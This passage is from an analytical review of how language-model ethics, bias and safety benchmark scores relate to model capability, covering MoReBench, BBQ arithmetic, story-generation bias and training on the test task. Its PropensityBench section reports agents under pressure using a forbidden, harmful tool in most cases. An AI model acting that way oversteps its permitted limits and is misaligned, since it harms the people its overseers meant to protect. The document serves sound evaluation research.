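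The thinking traces have a different problem, which is that the companies behind the closed models usually release only summaries of them, so a score partly reflects how much the summary leaves out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces and 74.3 on its answers. Chiu and colleagues report that the smallest model did best on traces in three of the five families they compared by size, and suggest that large models can reason without writing down every step. They report the same finding for final answers, but in their table the larger model scores about two points higher in two of those three families, Claude and Qwen.

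The 14 models did best at avoiding harm. Their final answers satisfied 85.1% of the harmlessness criteria on average, compared with 64.9% of the criteria for logical process, which concern how a response weighs one consideration against another. The harmlessness criteria are easier to satisfy. In the Himalayan example, both are things to avoid, so an empty response would satisfy them, whereas a logical criterion requires the response to make a particular connection. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed one logical criterion because it did not say that relying on an AI chess tutor could hurt students in tournaments.

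Chiu and colleagues also checked whether models that argue well favour particular values. They correlated each model's score with the priority it gives to each of 16 values, such as privacy, care and freedom. None of the correlations was statistically significant, which fits the idea that a model can argue well from many moral starting points. But the study had so few models that even a correlation of 0.51, for protection, was not significant.

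### The dispute over the expert criteria

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the test underrates models. The philosophers listed what a good analysis should contain, while the models had to write an analysis, which was then judged against that list. So Zhu and Lazar gave seven models the philosophers' task and measured how much of the human list each model's list covered.

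| Models, on 100 dilemmas | Share of human criteria in the model's own list (%) | Score of the model's open answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 83.6–89.0 | 68.2–71.9 |
| Four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) | 81.2–86.2 | 53.5–58.4 |

The small models trail by about 15 points on average when they write an answer, but by only about 3 when they write a list. So the measured effect of capability can be large or small depending on the task, even with the same dilemmas and human criteria. A list only requires the model to recognise what matters, which is close to moral knowledge. An open answer also requires it to select points and fit them into an argument, which takes more general skill. However, a long list has more chances to match a human criterion, and the models listed many considerations. Even in 100 cases that Zhu and Lazar chose to favour the human side, they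 counted 2.26 times as many considerations found only in the models' lists as found only in the philosophers'.

The wording of the criteria also affects scores. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs of criteria, one from a human and one from a model, that make much the same point, and scored the same response against both criteria in each pair. Responses met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model version 89.4% of the time. The human criteria often contain an extra condition, such as requiring a plan to be both suitable and humane. Chiu and colleagues had asked their experts for criteria that most good responses would meet, but Zhu and Lazar judged 44% of the criteria too specific. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the rewrites. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6.

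The gain from rewriting the criteria doesn't show that the models reason well, because more general criteria are easier to meet and would raise the scores of mediocre answers too. Language models also both rewrote the criteria and judged the answers. Zhu and Lazar concede that without human answers to the same dilemmas, nobody can say whether a score of 60% is above or below human level.

*MoReBench* contains a small comparison of that kind. To check their criteria, Chiu and colleagues had expert philosophers write high-quality arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. Under the same judge and formula, these averaged 53 out of 100, and other experts' arguments for the opposite choice averaged 55. The models' final answers averaged 72.3. The models' answers were probably longer, at about 4,900 characters, and 30 dilemmas is a small sample. Still, it is hard to call models poor at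 this task when the philosophers scored lower. This result supports Zhu and Lazar better than the rewriting does.

The results also suggest that size matters less than how a developer trained the model. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 72.4 on the original criteria, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 70.2 and close to Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.0. Qwen 2.5 7B, an older model of similar size, had scored 58.4 on the 100-case sample. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, with four billion parameters, reached 89.0. With scores that high, the test hardly separates the models, so a correlation with capability would not be very informative.

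### Kohlberg stages and the style of an argument

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted moral reasoning into six stages. People at the lowest stages reason from fear of punishment or self-interest, those at the middle stages appeal to approval and the law, and those at the highest appeal to abstract principles such as rights and dignity. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. "He'd go to prison" would be a stage 1 reason against the theft, and "theft is against the law" would be a stage 4 reason.

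In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas with three styles of prompt. A language model then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses, based on the justification given and regardless of the choice made. Stages 5 and 6 made up 86% of the responses, whereas about half of human adults reason at stage 4. The models' averages ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for the much larger Qwen3-235B Thinking, and the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17.

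Kasat and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.52 between model size and stage, with p < 0.05. For 13 models, the usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the link is less certain than reported. A separate analysis of 234 observations gives p = 0.003 for an effect of size, but those observations come from the same 13 models and aren't independent. Size explained only 5% of the variation in that analysis.

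In a regression in the paper's appendix, measures of the text, such as how dense its meaning is and how complex its sentences are, together explain 68% of the differences in average stage, compared with 27% for size alone. But the sample has only 13 models, and with so few, even random predictors can produce a high R². The expected R² for k random predictors and n models is k/(n − 1), so five would explain 42% of the variation on average, and eight would explain 67%. A high R² from such a regression is therefore weak evidence unless the regression also predicts the stages of models outside the sample.

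The text measures make it plausible that the judge rewards elaborate prose. Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism" and suspect that post-training teaches models to sound principled. As partial support, they write that Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that presumably received less such training, has a sparser moral vocabulary and lower stages. Their table doesn't support the claim about stages, since the programming model averages 5.33, above the similarly sized Qwen3-32B and above GPT-4o at 5.22.

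They also found that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that fit a lower stage. This would be a gap between how the models talk about morality and how they are disposed to act, but the measure is unreliable because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and a person can defend either choice in the Heinz dilemma at almost any stage. Chiu and colleagues used a more direct method and found a closer link between reasoning and choice. When they replaced the thinking of three models with an expert's argument for the opposite choice, the models changed their choice in 81% to 92% of cases. When the expert argued for the choice the model had already made, the models changed their choice in only 1% to 10% of cases.

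### Conduct under pressure

None of these studies shows what a model does when behaving well means giving something up. *PropensityBench*, the test of unsafe actions in agent tasks, comes closer, and it is designed to keep ability from affecting the score. An agent receives a routine work task and instructions saying that either of two tools would complete it. The instructions permit one tool and forbid the other, explaining the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, which the agent learns is not its fault. The agent then receives increasingly urgent messages demanding results. The benchmark covers 979 such scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure, including deadlines and shortages of money.

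The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in 79.0% of cases. The researchers conclude that general capability and propensity are largely separate, which fits the weak link to LMArena rank.

Ability still has some effect on scores, though. The agent must look up several pieces of information before it can call the permitted tool, while the forbidden one needs no input, so a less capable agent may find the harmful route easier. Scores also depend on whether the agent reads the tool descriptions. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but kept their descriptions and warnings, o4-mini's rate of unsafe choices rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. An agent that always acted on the description would have behaved the same way in both versions. Training text that taught a model to check what a tool does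 could therefore improve its score here without making it any more reluctant to cause harm.

### The studies side by side

The table includes the 2024 ETHICS result for reference. The strong relations come from samples ranging from very small to very large models, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| What is scored | Study | Models | Relation to capability or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labels | Ren and colleagues (ETHICS) | 26 chat models, 2023 to early 2024 | Strong: 0.82 with the capabilities score |
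| Agreement with human preferences | Takemoto | 75 configurations, 0.27 to 1,000 billion parameters | Fairly strong: −0.73 between size and distance from people |
| Quality of reasoning, by expert criteria | *MoReBench* | 14 reasoning models, 2025 | Weak and uncertain: −0.12 to 0.43 with four general measures |
| Quality of reasoning, by coverage of expert criteria | Zhu and Lazar | 3 frontier and 4 small models | Small gap for lists (about 3 points), larger for open answers (about 15) |
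| Style of justification, by Kohlberg stage | Kasat and colleagues | 13 models, 8 to 671 billion parameters | Moderate and uncertain: 0.52 with size, within a range of one stage |
| Conduct under pressure | *PropensityBench* | Open and closed frontier models, 2025 | Close to none: about 0.10 between safety and LMArena rank |

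## Bias scores, model size and the arithmetic behind them

A model's BBQ bias score depends on whom the model names, how often it guesses and how often it answers "unknown". The score can therefore rise or fall as the model becomes more competent, even if its leaning towards stereotypes stays the same. This may partly explain why the 2024 correlation between ambiguous BBQ and capability was negative among chat models and positive among base models.

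### The BBQ formulas

Accuracy on either half of BBQ doesn't show which way the wrong answers lean, so Parrish and colleagues added a directional score:

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1.

In the bakery example, the stereotyped answers are that the 70-year-old had trouble with the till and the 25-year-old had none. The score is 1 when every answer that names a person fits the stereotype, −1 when every such answer contradicts it, and 0 when they split evenly. A model that named the older person every time would also score 0, because half its answers would fit the stereotype and half would contradict it. Parrish and colleagues consider that habit a bias too, but they didn't design the score to measure it.

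For ambiguous items, they multiply the directional score by the error rate, on the grounds that a biased answer does more harm if it happens more often:

s_amb = (1 − accuracy) × s.

Here s comes from the answers to the ambiguous items. The error rate is then the share of answers that name someone, and the formula simplifies to

s_amb = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous items.

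One of their templates describes a tour of the dorm rooms of two students, one obese and one not. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, named the obese student 80.1% of the time when asked whose room was sloppy, and the other student 88.9% of the time when asked whose room was neat. The rest of its answers were "unknown". Every answer that named someone fitted the stereotype, so s is 1. The error rate averages 84.5% over the two questions, which makes the ambiguous score 0.845. This is an extreme case from only 72 questions.

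For disambiguated items, the bias score is s itself, which counts correct answers too. The text supports the stereotype in half of these items and contradicts it in the other half. If a model never answers "unknown", s therefore equals its accuracy on the items that support the stereotype minus its accuracy on those that contradict it.

Some later versions of BBQ use this difference in accuracy as the bias score, which differs from the original score when a model sometimes answers "unknown". Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 items that fit the stereotype and 70 of 100 that contradict it, and answers "unknown" on the rest. The difference in accuracy is 0.20, but the original formula gives 2 × 90/160 − 1 = 0.125. So disambiguated bias scores from different papers are not always comparable.

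### Three invented models

Three invented models, each tested on 600 ambiguous and 600 disambiguated items, illustrate which behaviors the formulas can distinguish. Guesser picks one of the three options at random. Leaner understands the text well but relies on stereotypes. On ambiguous items it answers "unknown" 180 times, gives the stereotyped answer 315 times and gives the opposite answer 105 times. On disambiguated items it is right 98% of the time when the facts fit the stereotype and 92% of the time when they don't. Abstainer answers "unknown" to everything.

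| | Guesser | Leaner | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous accuracy | 33% | 30% | 100% |
| Ambiguous answers naming a person: share stereotyped | 50% | 75% | none given |
| Ambiguous bias score | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Disambiguated accuracy | 33% | 95% | 0% |
| Disambiguated bias score | 0 | 0.06 | undefined |

Guesser and Abstainer both have a perfect ambiguous bias score, though neither is useful. Ambiguous accuracy shows Guesser's failure but barely distinguishes it from Leaner. Disambiguated accuracy separates all three, but it ranks Leaner best and hardly reflects its prejudice. A reader therefore needs at least the ambiguous bias score and both accuracies. Averaging the two accuracies is worse than reporting either, since it puts Leaner first at 62.5%, ahead of Abstainer at 50%.

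Real results can be just as unclear when they combine the two halves of the test. On *PakBBQ*, the adaptation for Pakistan, Hashmat and colleagues report overall English accuracies of 80% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 82% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 82% for the full GPT-4.1. On the new local templates, accuracy was 68% for Nano, 62% for Mini and 49% for the full model. The larger models may have named someone more often when the text didn't settle the answer, or struggled more with the Urdu in Roman letters, and the combined figures fit either explanation.

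### How guessing and caution change the score

Leaner's score also depends on how well it reads. Suppose that an earlier version of the model loses track of the text in a share g of the items and then picks an option at random. When it follows the text of an ambiguous item, it answers "unknown" with probability u and otherwise gives the stereotyped answer with probability p. Random picks cancel out on average, so

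s_amb = (1 − g)(1 − u)(2p − 1).

For Leaner, g is 0, u is 0.3 and p is 0.75, which gives a bias score of 0.35. If the earlier version failed to follow 80% of the items but had the same u and p, its score would be 0.07, with 33% ambiguous accuracy and 46% disambiguated accuracy. Training that improved only its reading comprehension would raise disambiguated accuracy from 46% to 95% and increase the bias score fivefold, without changing the model's preference for stereotyped answers.

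Caution lowers the score. If post-training then raised u from 0.3 to 0.9, the score would drop to 0.05, again with no change in whom the model names when it names someone. A model's score can therefore start low because the model can't understand the text, rise as it learns to, and fall again once it has learned to abstain.

The directional score s removes the effect of u but not of g, since random answers also pull s towards zero. In this example, s rises from about 0.10 to 0.50 as the guessing stops. Extended reasoning could also raise or lower the ambiguous score, because writing out the case may reduce guessing but may also make a model more likely to answer "unknown". Comparing bias scores with and without reasoning therefore isn't enough to tell whether reasoning makes a model rely less on stereotypes.

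### Early results on scale

In the first BBQ results, more capable models were more biased. Parrish and colleagues found that 56% of the errors on ambiguous items matched the stereotype for RoBERTa-Base, 59% for RoBERTa-Large, 62% and 68% for the two sizes of DeBERTaV3, and 76% to 77% for UnifiedQA, the most capable model they tested. These percentages correspond to directional scores of 0.12 to 0.54. A year later, the paper on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, reported that social bias typically grew with scale when the context was ambiguous, but that suitable prompts could reduce it.

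Less guessing could explain part of this rise. But it can't raise the stereotyped share of errors to 77% unless the model also favors stereotyped answers when it does follow the text. Without that preference, the share would stay at 50% however well the model read.

### Model size in the Spanish and Catalan versions

*ESBBQ and CABBQ* (Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues, 2025) adapted BBQ to Spanish and Catalan, drawing partly on a public survey of stereotypes in Spain. Each version has 27,320 questions. The paper tested 17 base models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the developer's instruction-tuned version of each.

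Six of the model families came in more than one size. In Spanish, the larger base models in five of these families were less accurate on ambiguous items and had higher bias scores. Accuracy on disambiguated items rose with size in all six. The Catalan results were much the same.

The table gives some of the Spanish results. Its fourth column is the average bias score divided by the average error rate, so it is approximate.

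| Model | Ambiguous accuracy (%) | Ambiguous bias score | Share of ambiguous errors that are stereotyped (%) | Disambiguated accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, base | 45 | 0.02 | 52 | 44 |
| EuroLLM 9B, base | 7 | 0.16 | 59 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 20 | 0.03 | 52 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 6 | 0.23 | 62 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructed | 93 | 0.01 | 57 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instructed | 59 | 0.12 | 65 | 79 |
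| Gemma 3 12B, instructed | 79 | 0.10 | 74 | 83 |

Among the 17 base models, the ambiguous bias score ranks models almost exactly as disambiguated accuracy does, with a rank correlation of 0.96. For these models, a score meant to measure prejudice is close to a measure of reading comprehension, except that better readers get worse scores. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found a weak correlation in the opposite direction among a different set of base models, using English questions, so the link isn't a fixed property of BBQ.

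The small models' high accuracy on ambiguous items is also less impressive than it looks. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues computed the probability each model assigned to 11 possible answers and took the most probable one, instead of asking the model for a letter. Two of the answers named a person and nine meant "unknown", so a model that picked at random would be right on 82% of the ambiguous items. EuroLLM 1.7B scored 45% on the ambiguous half and 44% on the half where the text gives the answer, which suggests that it chose "unknown" about as often in both.

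In instruction-trained models, by contrast, ambiguous accuracy rises with size in most families, but in FLOR it falls from 31% to 11%. The rank correlation between disambiguated accuracy and ambiguous bias drops to about 0.72, partly because the two larger Qwen models almost always answer "unknown" and so have very little measured bias.

But not all of Qwen's improvement is better judgement. In the 7B model, instruction training raised ambiguous accuracy from 6% to 93% but lowered disambiguated accuracy from 86% to 77%. The model probably became more likely to answer "unknown" even when the passage contained the answer, which makes it more like Abstainer. Mistral 7B improved from 14% to 69% on ambiguous items and from 76% to 84% on disambiguated ones, so it must have become better at distinguishing the two.

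The Gemma models show that a bias score can improve while a model's errors become more stereotyped. From 4B to 12B, the instructed model's ambiguous score improves slightly, from 0.12 to 0.10, but the share of its errors that fit the stereotype rises from about 65% to 74%. The score still improves because the larger model names someone about half as often. The larger model may be more prejudiced, but the rise could also be a selection effect. A model that learns to abstain may do so first on items where the stereotype is weak, which would leave mostly items with strong stereotypes among its remaining errors.

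Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues also write that the instructed models with the highest disambiguated accuracy tend to have the highest disambiguated bias, and ask whether social bias is inseparable from knowledge of language and the world. Their Spanish scores don't show that tendency, since the correlation between the two across the 17 instructed models is about −0.1. For example, Gemma 3 12B answers 83% of the disambiguated items correctly with a bias score of 0.01, while Qwen2.5 1.5B answers 69% correctly with a score of 0.09.

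Disambiguated bias scores are hard to compare across models because accuracy limits how large they can be. If a model answers a share A of the items correctly, and A is at least 0.5, its accuracy on items that fit the stereotype and on items that contradict it can differ by at most 2(1 − A). The instructed Salamandra 7B has a gap of 0.08 at 91% accuracy, which is over 40% of the possible maximum. It gets about 5% of the items that fit the stereotype wrong and 13% of those that contradict it. FLOR 6.3B, a base model, has a gap of 0.05 at 57% accuracy, with error rates of about 40% and 45%. Salamandra's errors therefore depend much more on the stereotype than FLOR's do, even though the two scores are similar.

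### Salamandra's results in English

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which also produced the Spanish and Catalan tests, built the Salamandra models for European languages, especially those of Spain. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives results on the original English BBQ for the models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The developers had not yet aligned the instruction-tuned versions with human preferences.

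| Salamandra model | Ambiguous accuracy (%) | Ambiguous bias score | Disambiguated accuracy (%) | Disambiguated bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | 3 | 0.02 | 54 | 0.04 |
| 2B, instructed | 2 | 0.04 | 67 | 0.05 |
| 7B, base | 3 | 0.08 | 79 | 0.04 |
| 7B, instructed | 4 | 0.15 | 92 | 0.02 |

All four models nearly always name someone, so differences in caution can't explain the scores on ambiguous items. The small base model picks the stereotyped person in about 51% of its errors, but it also gets only 54% of the disambiguated items right, where random guessing between the two people would get 50%. Its low bias score is therefore about what one would expect from a model that can hardly extract answers from the passages. The large instructed model does this well, and about 58% of its ambiguous errors fit the stereotype.

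The large instructed model stereotypes the most of the four when the text doesn't settle the answer, but it has the lowest bias score on disambiguated items, where the text does. The report concludes that the larger and instructed models rely more on bias, but warns that the weaker models' low scores don't show they are free from it. The warning seems right, and it weakens the conclusion, because one can't tell how much bias the 2B models would show if they understood the questions.

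### Vacuous neutrality

In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2025) use the term "vacuous neutrality" for a low bias score that a model gets by guessing, abstaining indiscriminately or repeatedly choosing the same option. They tested nine small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Phi families on BBQ in four stages. A model had to show low bias, answer correctly, say "unknown" at the right times and spread its choices sensibly over options A, B and C.

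All nine models passed the first stage, with most bias scores between −15% and 15%. The other stages eliminated all but Phi-3.5-Mini and Phi-4-Mini. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, had F1 scores below 9% on ambiguous items about age and nationality but above 80% when the text gave the answer. F1 combines how often a model is right when it picks an option with the share of that option's correct cases it finds.

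The Qwen models had almost no measured bias and an F1 score of only about 16% on ambiguous items. A model that always answers "A" would get a similar F1 score if the correct answer were equally often A, B or C. Its F1 would be 50% for A and 0% for B and C, which averages to about 17%. Its bias score would also be near zero, because A is the stereotyped person as often as the other one. Qwen2.5-3B seems to come close to this behavior. Its choices among A, B and C scored below 0.10 on a scale where 0 means always picking the same letter and 1 means the right spread.

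In Spanish, though, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B got 86% of ambiguous items right, also with almost no bias. They scored the wording of the answers instead of asking for a letter. The low English result may therefore reflect how the model handles lettered options more than how it deals with missing information. If so, training on multiple-choice questions could raise its BBQ accuracy a great deal without changing how it treats any social group.

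### Multiple-choice answers and stories

A bias score is most useful if it predicts what a model does outside the test. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by turning BBQ passages into story openings, in English and Korean. In an invented example, a man and a woman leave a company. "One" wants to stay at home with the children and "the other" has an offer from a rival firm. The model continues the story, and GPT-4 reads the whole text and answers a BBQ question such as "Who wanted to stay at home?"

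The model writes each story twice, with the two people introduced in opposite orders. The pair counts as neutral if both stories leave the roles open, or if the roles follow the order of introduction. The bias score is the share of stories that fit the stereotype minus the share that contradict it, and neutral pairs add nothing. It has the same form as BBQ's ambiguous score.

Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, were neutral in 55% to 69% of cases in English and 49% to 61% in Korean. All ten were biased towards the stereotype, with scores from 0.10 to 0.18 in English and 0.13 to 0.25 in Korean.

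The story scores did not rise with the BBQ scores, so these results don't suggest that a good BBQ score carries over to stories. The coefficient relating the two bias scores was 0.015 in English (p = 0.83) and −0.102 in Korean (p = 0.048). The coefficient between accuracy on ambiguous BBQ items and neutrality in stories was −0.019 in English (p = 0.70) and −0.056 in Korean (p = 0.03). The slight negative relations in Korean are weak evidence because they come from only ten models and have p-values close to 0.05.

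Jin and colleagues note that within a model family, the stronger models tend to have lower BBQ bias but higher story bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have story scores of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.16 in English and 0.13, 0.21 and 0.25 in Korean. Claude is an exception in English, where the stronger 3.5 Sonnet has a lower story score than Claude 3 Haiku, though its results varied a lot between runs.

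One possible reason is that BBQ offers "unknown" as an option, and developers can train a model to choose it when the text doesn't settle a question. A request to continue a story doesn't offer that option. The model usually has to decide who plays which role, and a model that writes well gives characters a history and motives, which leaves more room for stereotypes. Competence may also affect the story score, since a weak model that always gives the first role to the first person mentioned counts as neutral.

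### What a gain on each half would indicate

Suppose a developer adds text to a corpus and disambiguated accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The obvious explanation is that the model reads better. If the text mainly weakened a stereotype, the gain should come from the items whose facts contradict it. Accuracy might rise from 60% to 80% on those items and stay at 80% on the others. This comparison loses its value close to perfect accuracy, because the largest possible gap between the two kinds of item shrinks from 60 points at 70% accuracy to 10 points at 95%.

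A rise in ambiguous accuracy means the model answers "unknown" more often, and disambiguated accuracy can show whether it does so selectively. If disambiguated accuracy falls, the model has probably learned from the training text to abstain whatever the passage says. If it holds steady, the model has learned to recognize when an answer isn't justified, which is a real change in its default behavior. But this doesn't show that the stereotype is weaker. Leaner could go from 30% to 80% ambiguous accuracy while 75% of its remaining errors still fitted the stereotype.

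*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result, but from debiasing methods rather than new training text. Two of these methods reduced bias on ambiguous items about gender, nationality and religion, with little effect on accuracy on disambiguated ones. The evaluation measured only accuracy on each set of items, so it shows that the models abstained more selectively, but not whether their remaining errors leaned less towards stereotypes.

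Scores on the two halves can also move in opposite directions. When Manduru and Domeniconi fine-tuned models on the task, performance improved on disambiguated items and got worse on ambiguous ones. A developer who reported only one half would have concluded that the training had helped or done harm, depending on the half.

The most direct sign of weaker stereotyping would be a fall in the stereotyped share of errors on ambiguous questions, say from 75% to 55%. Accuracy on disambiguated questions would also have to hold steady, because a model that had only started answering more randomly would move towards 50% too. The change might still be limited to short questions that offer "unknown" as an option, especially if the added text contained similar questions. Given what Jin and colleagues found, a developer who wants a model to write fairer stories would have to test its story writing directly.

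## What a correlation across models can say about changing the corpus

That developer compares one model before and after a change of training text, whereas most of the evidence compares different models. Ren and colleagues' correlation of 82.2% between ETHICS and the capabilities score means that more capable models usually score higher on ETHICS. It doesn't show that a corpus that raises a model's ETHICS score does so by making the model more capable. Similarly, taller schoolchildren know more words, mainly because they are older, but hormone treatment that makes a child grow faster doesn't increase the child's vocabulary.

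### A score as a sum of parts

For small changes, one can treat a benchmark score S as a weighted sum:

S = w_C·C + w_D·D + w_F·F + e.

Here C is the model's general capability, D is the disposition the developer wants to change, F is the model's familiarity with the format of the test, and e is noise. Each weight w is the number of points that one extra unit adds to the score. The effect of a new corpus is the sum of the changes it causes:

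ΔS = w_C·ΔC + w_D·ΔD + w_F·ΔF + Δe.

A study of many models gives neither the weights nor the changes. It gives a slope b, which is how much the score rises, on average, with each unit of capability from one model to the next. More capable models usually differ in other ways too, and the slope absorbs those differences:

b = w_C + w_D·k_D + w_F·k_F,

where k_D and k_F are the average amounts by which disposition and familiarity rise with each unit of capability.

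Suppose the true weights are 3 for capability, 2 for disposition and 4 for familiarity. Suppose also that the companies with the best models do the most post-training and the most practice on exam-style questions, so that each unit of capability comes with 0.25 units of disposition (k_D) and 0.5 units of familiarity (k_F). The slope across models is then 3 + 2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.5 = 5.5, nearly twice the true weight on capability. Now suppose a developer tries two corpora, and each raises the ETHICS score from 64% to 70%. One consists of advice columns and court judgments that end in a short verdict, and the other of long conversations about everyday conflicts, without verdicts.

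| Points gained (invented) | Verdicts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| From capability | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 |
| From disposition | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 |
| From familiarity | 4 × 1.1 = 4.4 | 4 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Capability's share, estimated from the slope | 5.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 | 5.5 × 1.0 = 5.5 |
| Remainder, which the developer credits to disposition | 4.9 | 0.5 |

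Even if the developer measures the change in capability perfectly, using the slope puts the two corpora in the wrong order. The verdicts seem to have changed the model's disposition a great deal and the conversations hardly at all, but the conversations actually changed it three times as much.

The weights also vary from model to model. In the BBQ formula, for instance, the same change in a model's leaning towards stereotypes moves the score five times as much if the model follows every item as it does if the model follows only a fifth of them. There is also more than one kind of capability. A corpus could raise C by improving the model's algebra, which would raise its ETHICS score only a little, or by improving its grasp of stories, which would raise the score a lot.

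A high correlation with a steep slope makes capability a likely explanation for a gain, so the developer should measure capability before claiming another cause. A low correlation doesn't rule capability out, because the terms in b can cancel if more capable models happen to have a worse disposition. In that case, a corpus that only improved the model's reading would still raise its score.

### Familiarity with the task

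The familiarity term can be large. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. By then, some developers had begun to mix instructions and question-answer templates into pretraining, or to choose their training text by its effect on benchmark scores. This practice, which the paper calls training on the test task, isn't cheating, as training on the test questions themselves would be.

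The researchers then trained every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and 600,000 mathematics problems. After that, the newer models led by half a point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant.

They also ran an experiment that is closer to a developer's situation, because it changed the scores of existing models. They trained the older models on a single pass through the practice material. MMLU scores rose by about 9 points and GSM8K scores by about 22, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. Across the 56 models, a curve based on compute and training date had fitted the MMLU scores very well (R² = 0.94). The compute part of that curve would have predicted almost no gain from 30 million tokens of practice questions.

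Some of the gain on GSM8K must reflect better mathematical ability, since the practice material included 200 million tokens of mathematics. The evidence that format matters is better for multiple-choice tests. ARC, which tests school science, and HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, are usually scored by picking the answer text that the model finds most probable. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead over older ones at equal compute. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same answers as lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU, although both versions required the same knowledge. This supports the earlier suspicion that quiz practice alone could raise a BBQ score.

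Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training set before testing it. This raised the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models both benchmarks put in the same order. After fine-tuning, a single component accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The researchers suggest that the smaller components in ordinary benchmark tables may reflect how much each model has trained on particular tasks.

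If they are right, practice accounts for part of what remains in an ethics score after an adjustment for capability. Neither study tested this on ETHICS or BBQ, where it would be harder to test. Practice on ETHICS stories would teach a model both the format and which labels the annotators chose, which is the moral knowledge the benchmark is meant to measure. Added text may also contain near-copies of the test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) warn that test data in a training corpus makes a benchmark score a biased estimate of performance beyond the test.

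### Partial rank correlation

Researchers often use a partial correlation to control for capability when comparing two scores. Wang and colleagues, whose audit of agent-safety tests gave the R-Judge results mentioned earlier, first rank the models on both scores and on capability. For each score, they fit a line that predicts the models' ranks from their capability ranks. They keep the residuals, which show how far each model's rank is above or below the one predicted from its capability. Then they compute the rank correlation between the two sets of residuals.

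A standard formula does almost the same without the intermediate steps. For scores x and y and capability c,

ρ(x, y | c) = (ρ_xy − ρ_xc·ρ_yc) / √[(1 − ρ_xc²)(1 − ρ_yc²)].

Across the six invented models from Ash to Hazel, the scores for moral labels and for not flattering have a correlation of −0.60, so models that do better on moral labels tend to flatter more. But the capabilities score has a correlation of 0.89 with the first score and −0.66 with the second, which alone would produce a correlation of about −0.58 between them. When the formula is used to control for capabilities, the correlation shrinks to −0.05.

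The formula uses the residuals as they are, whereas Wang and colleagues rank them first. For the six invented models, ranking changes the result from −0.05 to −0.43. Six models are too few to show whether any correlation remains. When Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 real models, each of the three estimates they report changed by 0.08 or less.

### An audit of agent-safety tests

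The audit covers up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. It measures capability by averaging standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and on the 198 questions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Its clearest result concerns R-Judge, whose unsafe-or-harmless labels yield several scores. These scores differ widely in their correlation with capability across 20 models.

| R-Judge score | What earns credit | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
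|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (the official score) | Finding unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | Both kinds of record, equally | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | Unsafe records only | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | Harmless records only | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Recall and specificity depend on how well a model tells safe records from unsafe ones and on how readily it calls a record unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, labeled almost every record unsafe. Its specificity was 0.04, and its balanced accuracy was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Calling more records unsafe raises recall and lowers specificity. Balanced accuracy averages the two, so these effects largely cancel, and it mostly measures how well the model tells the records apart. That probably explains why balanced accuracy correlates with MMLU scores and specificity barely does.

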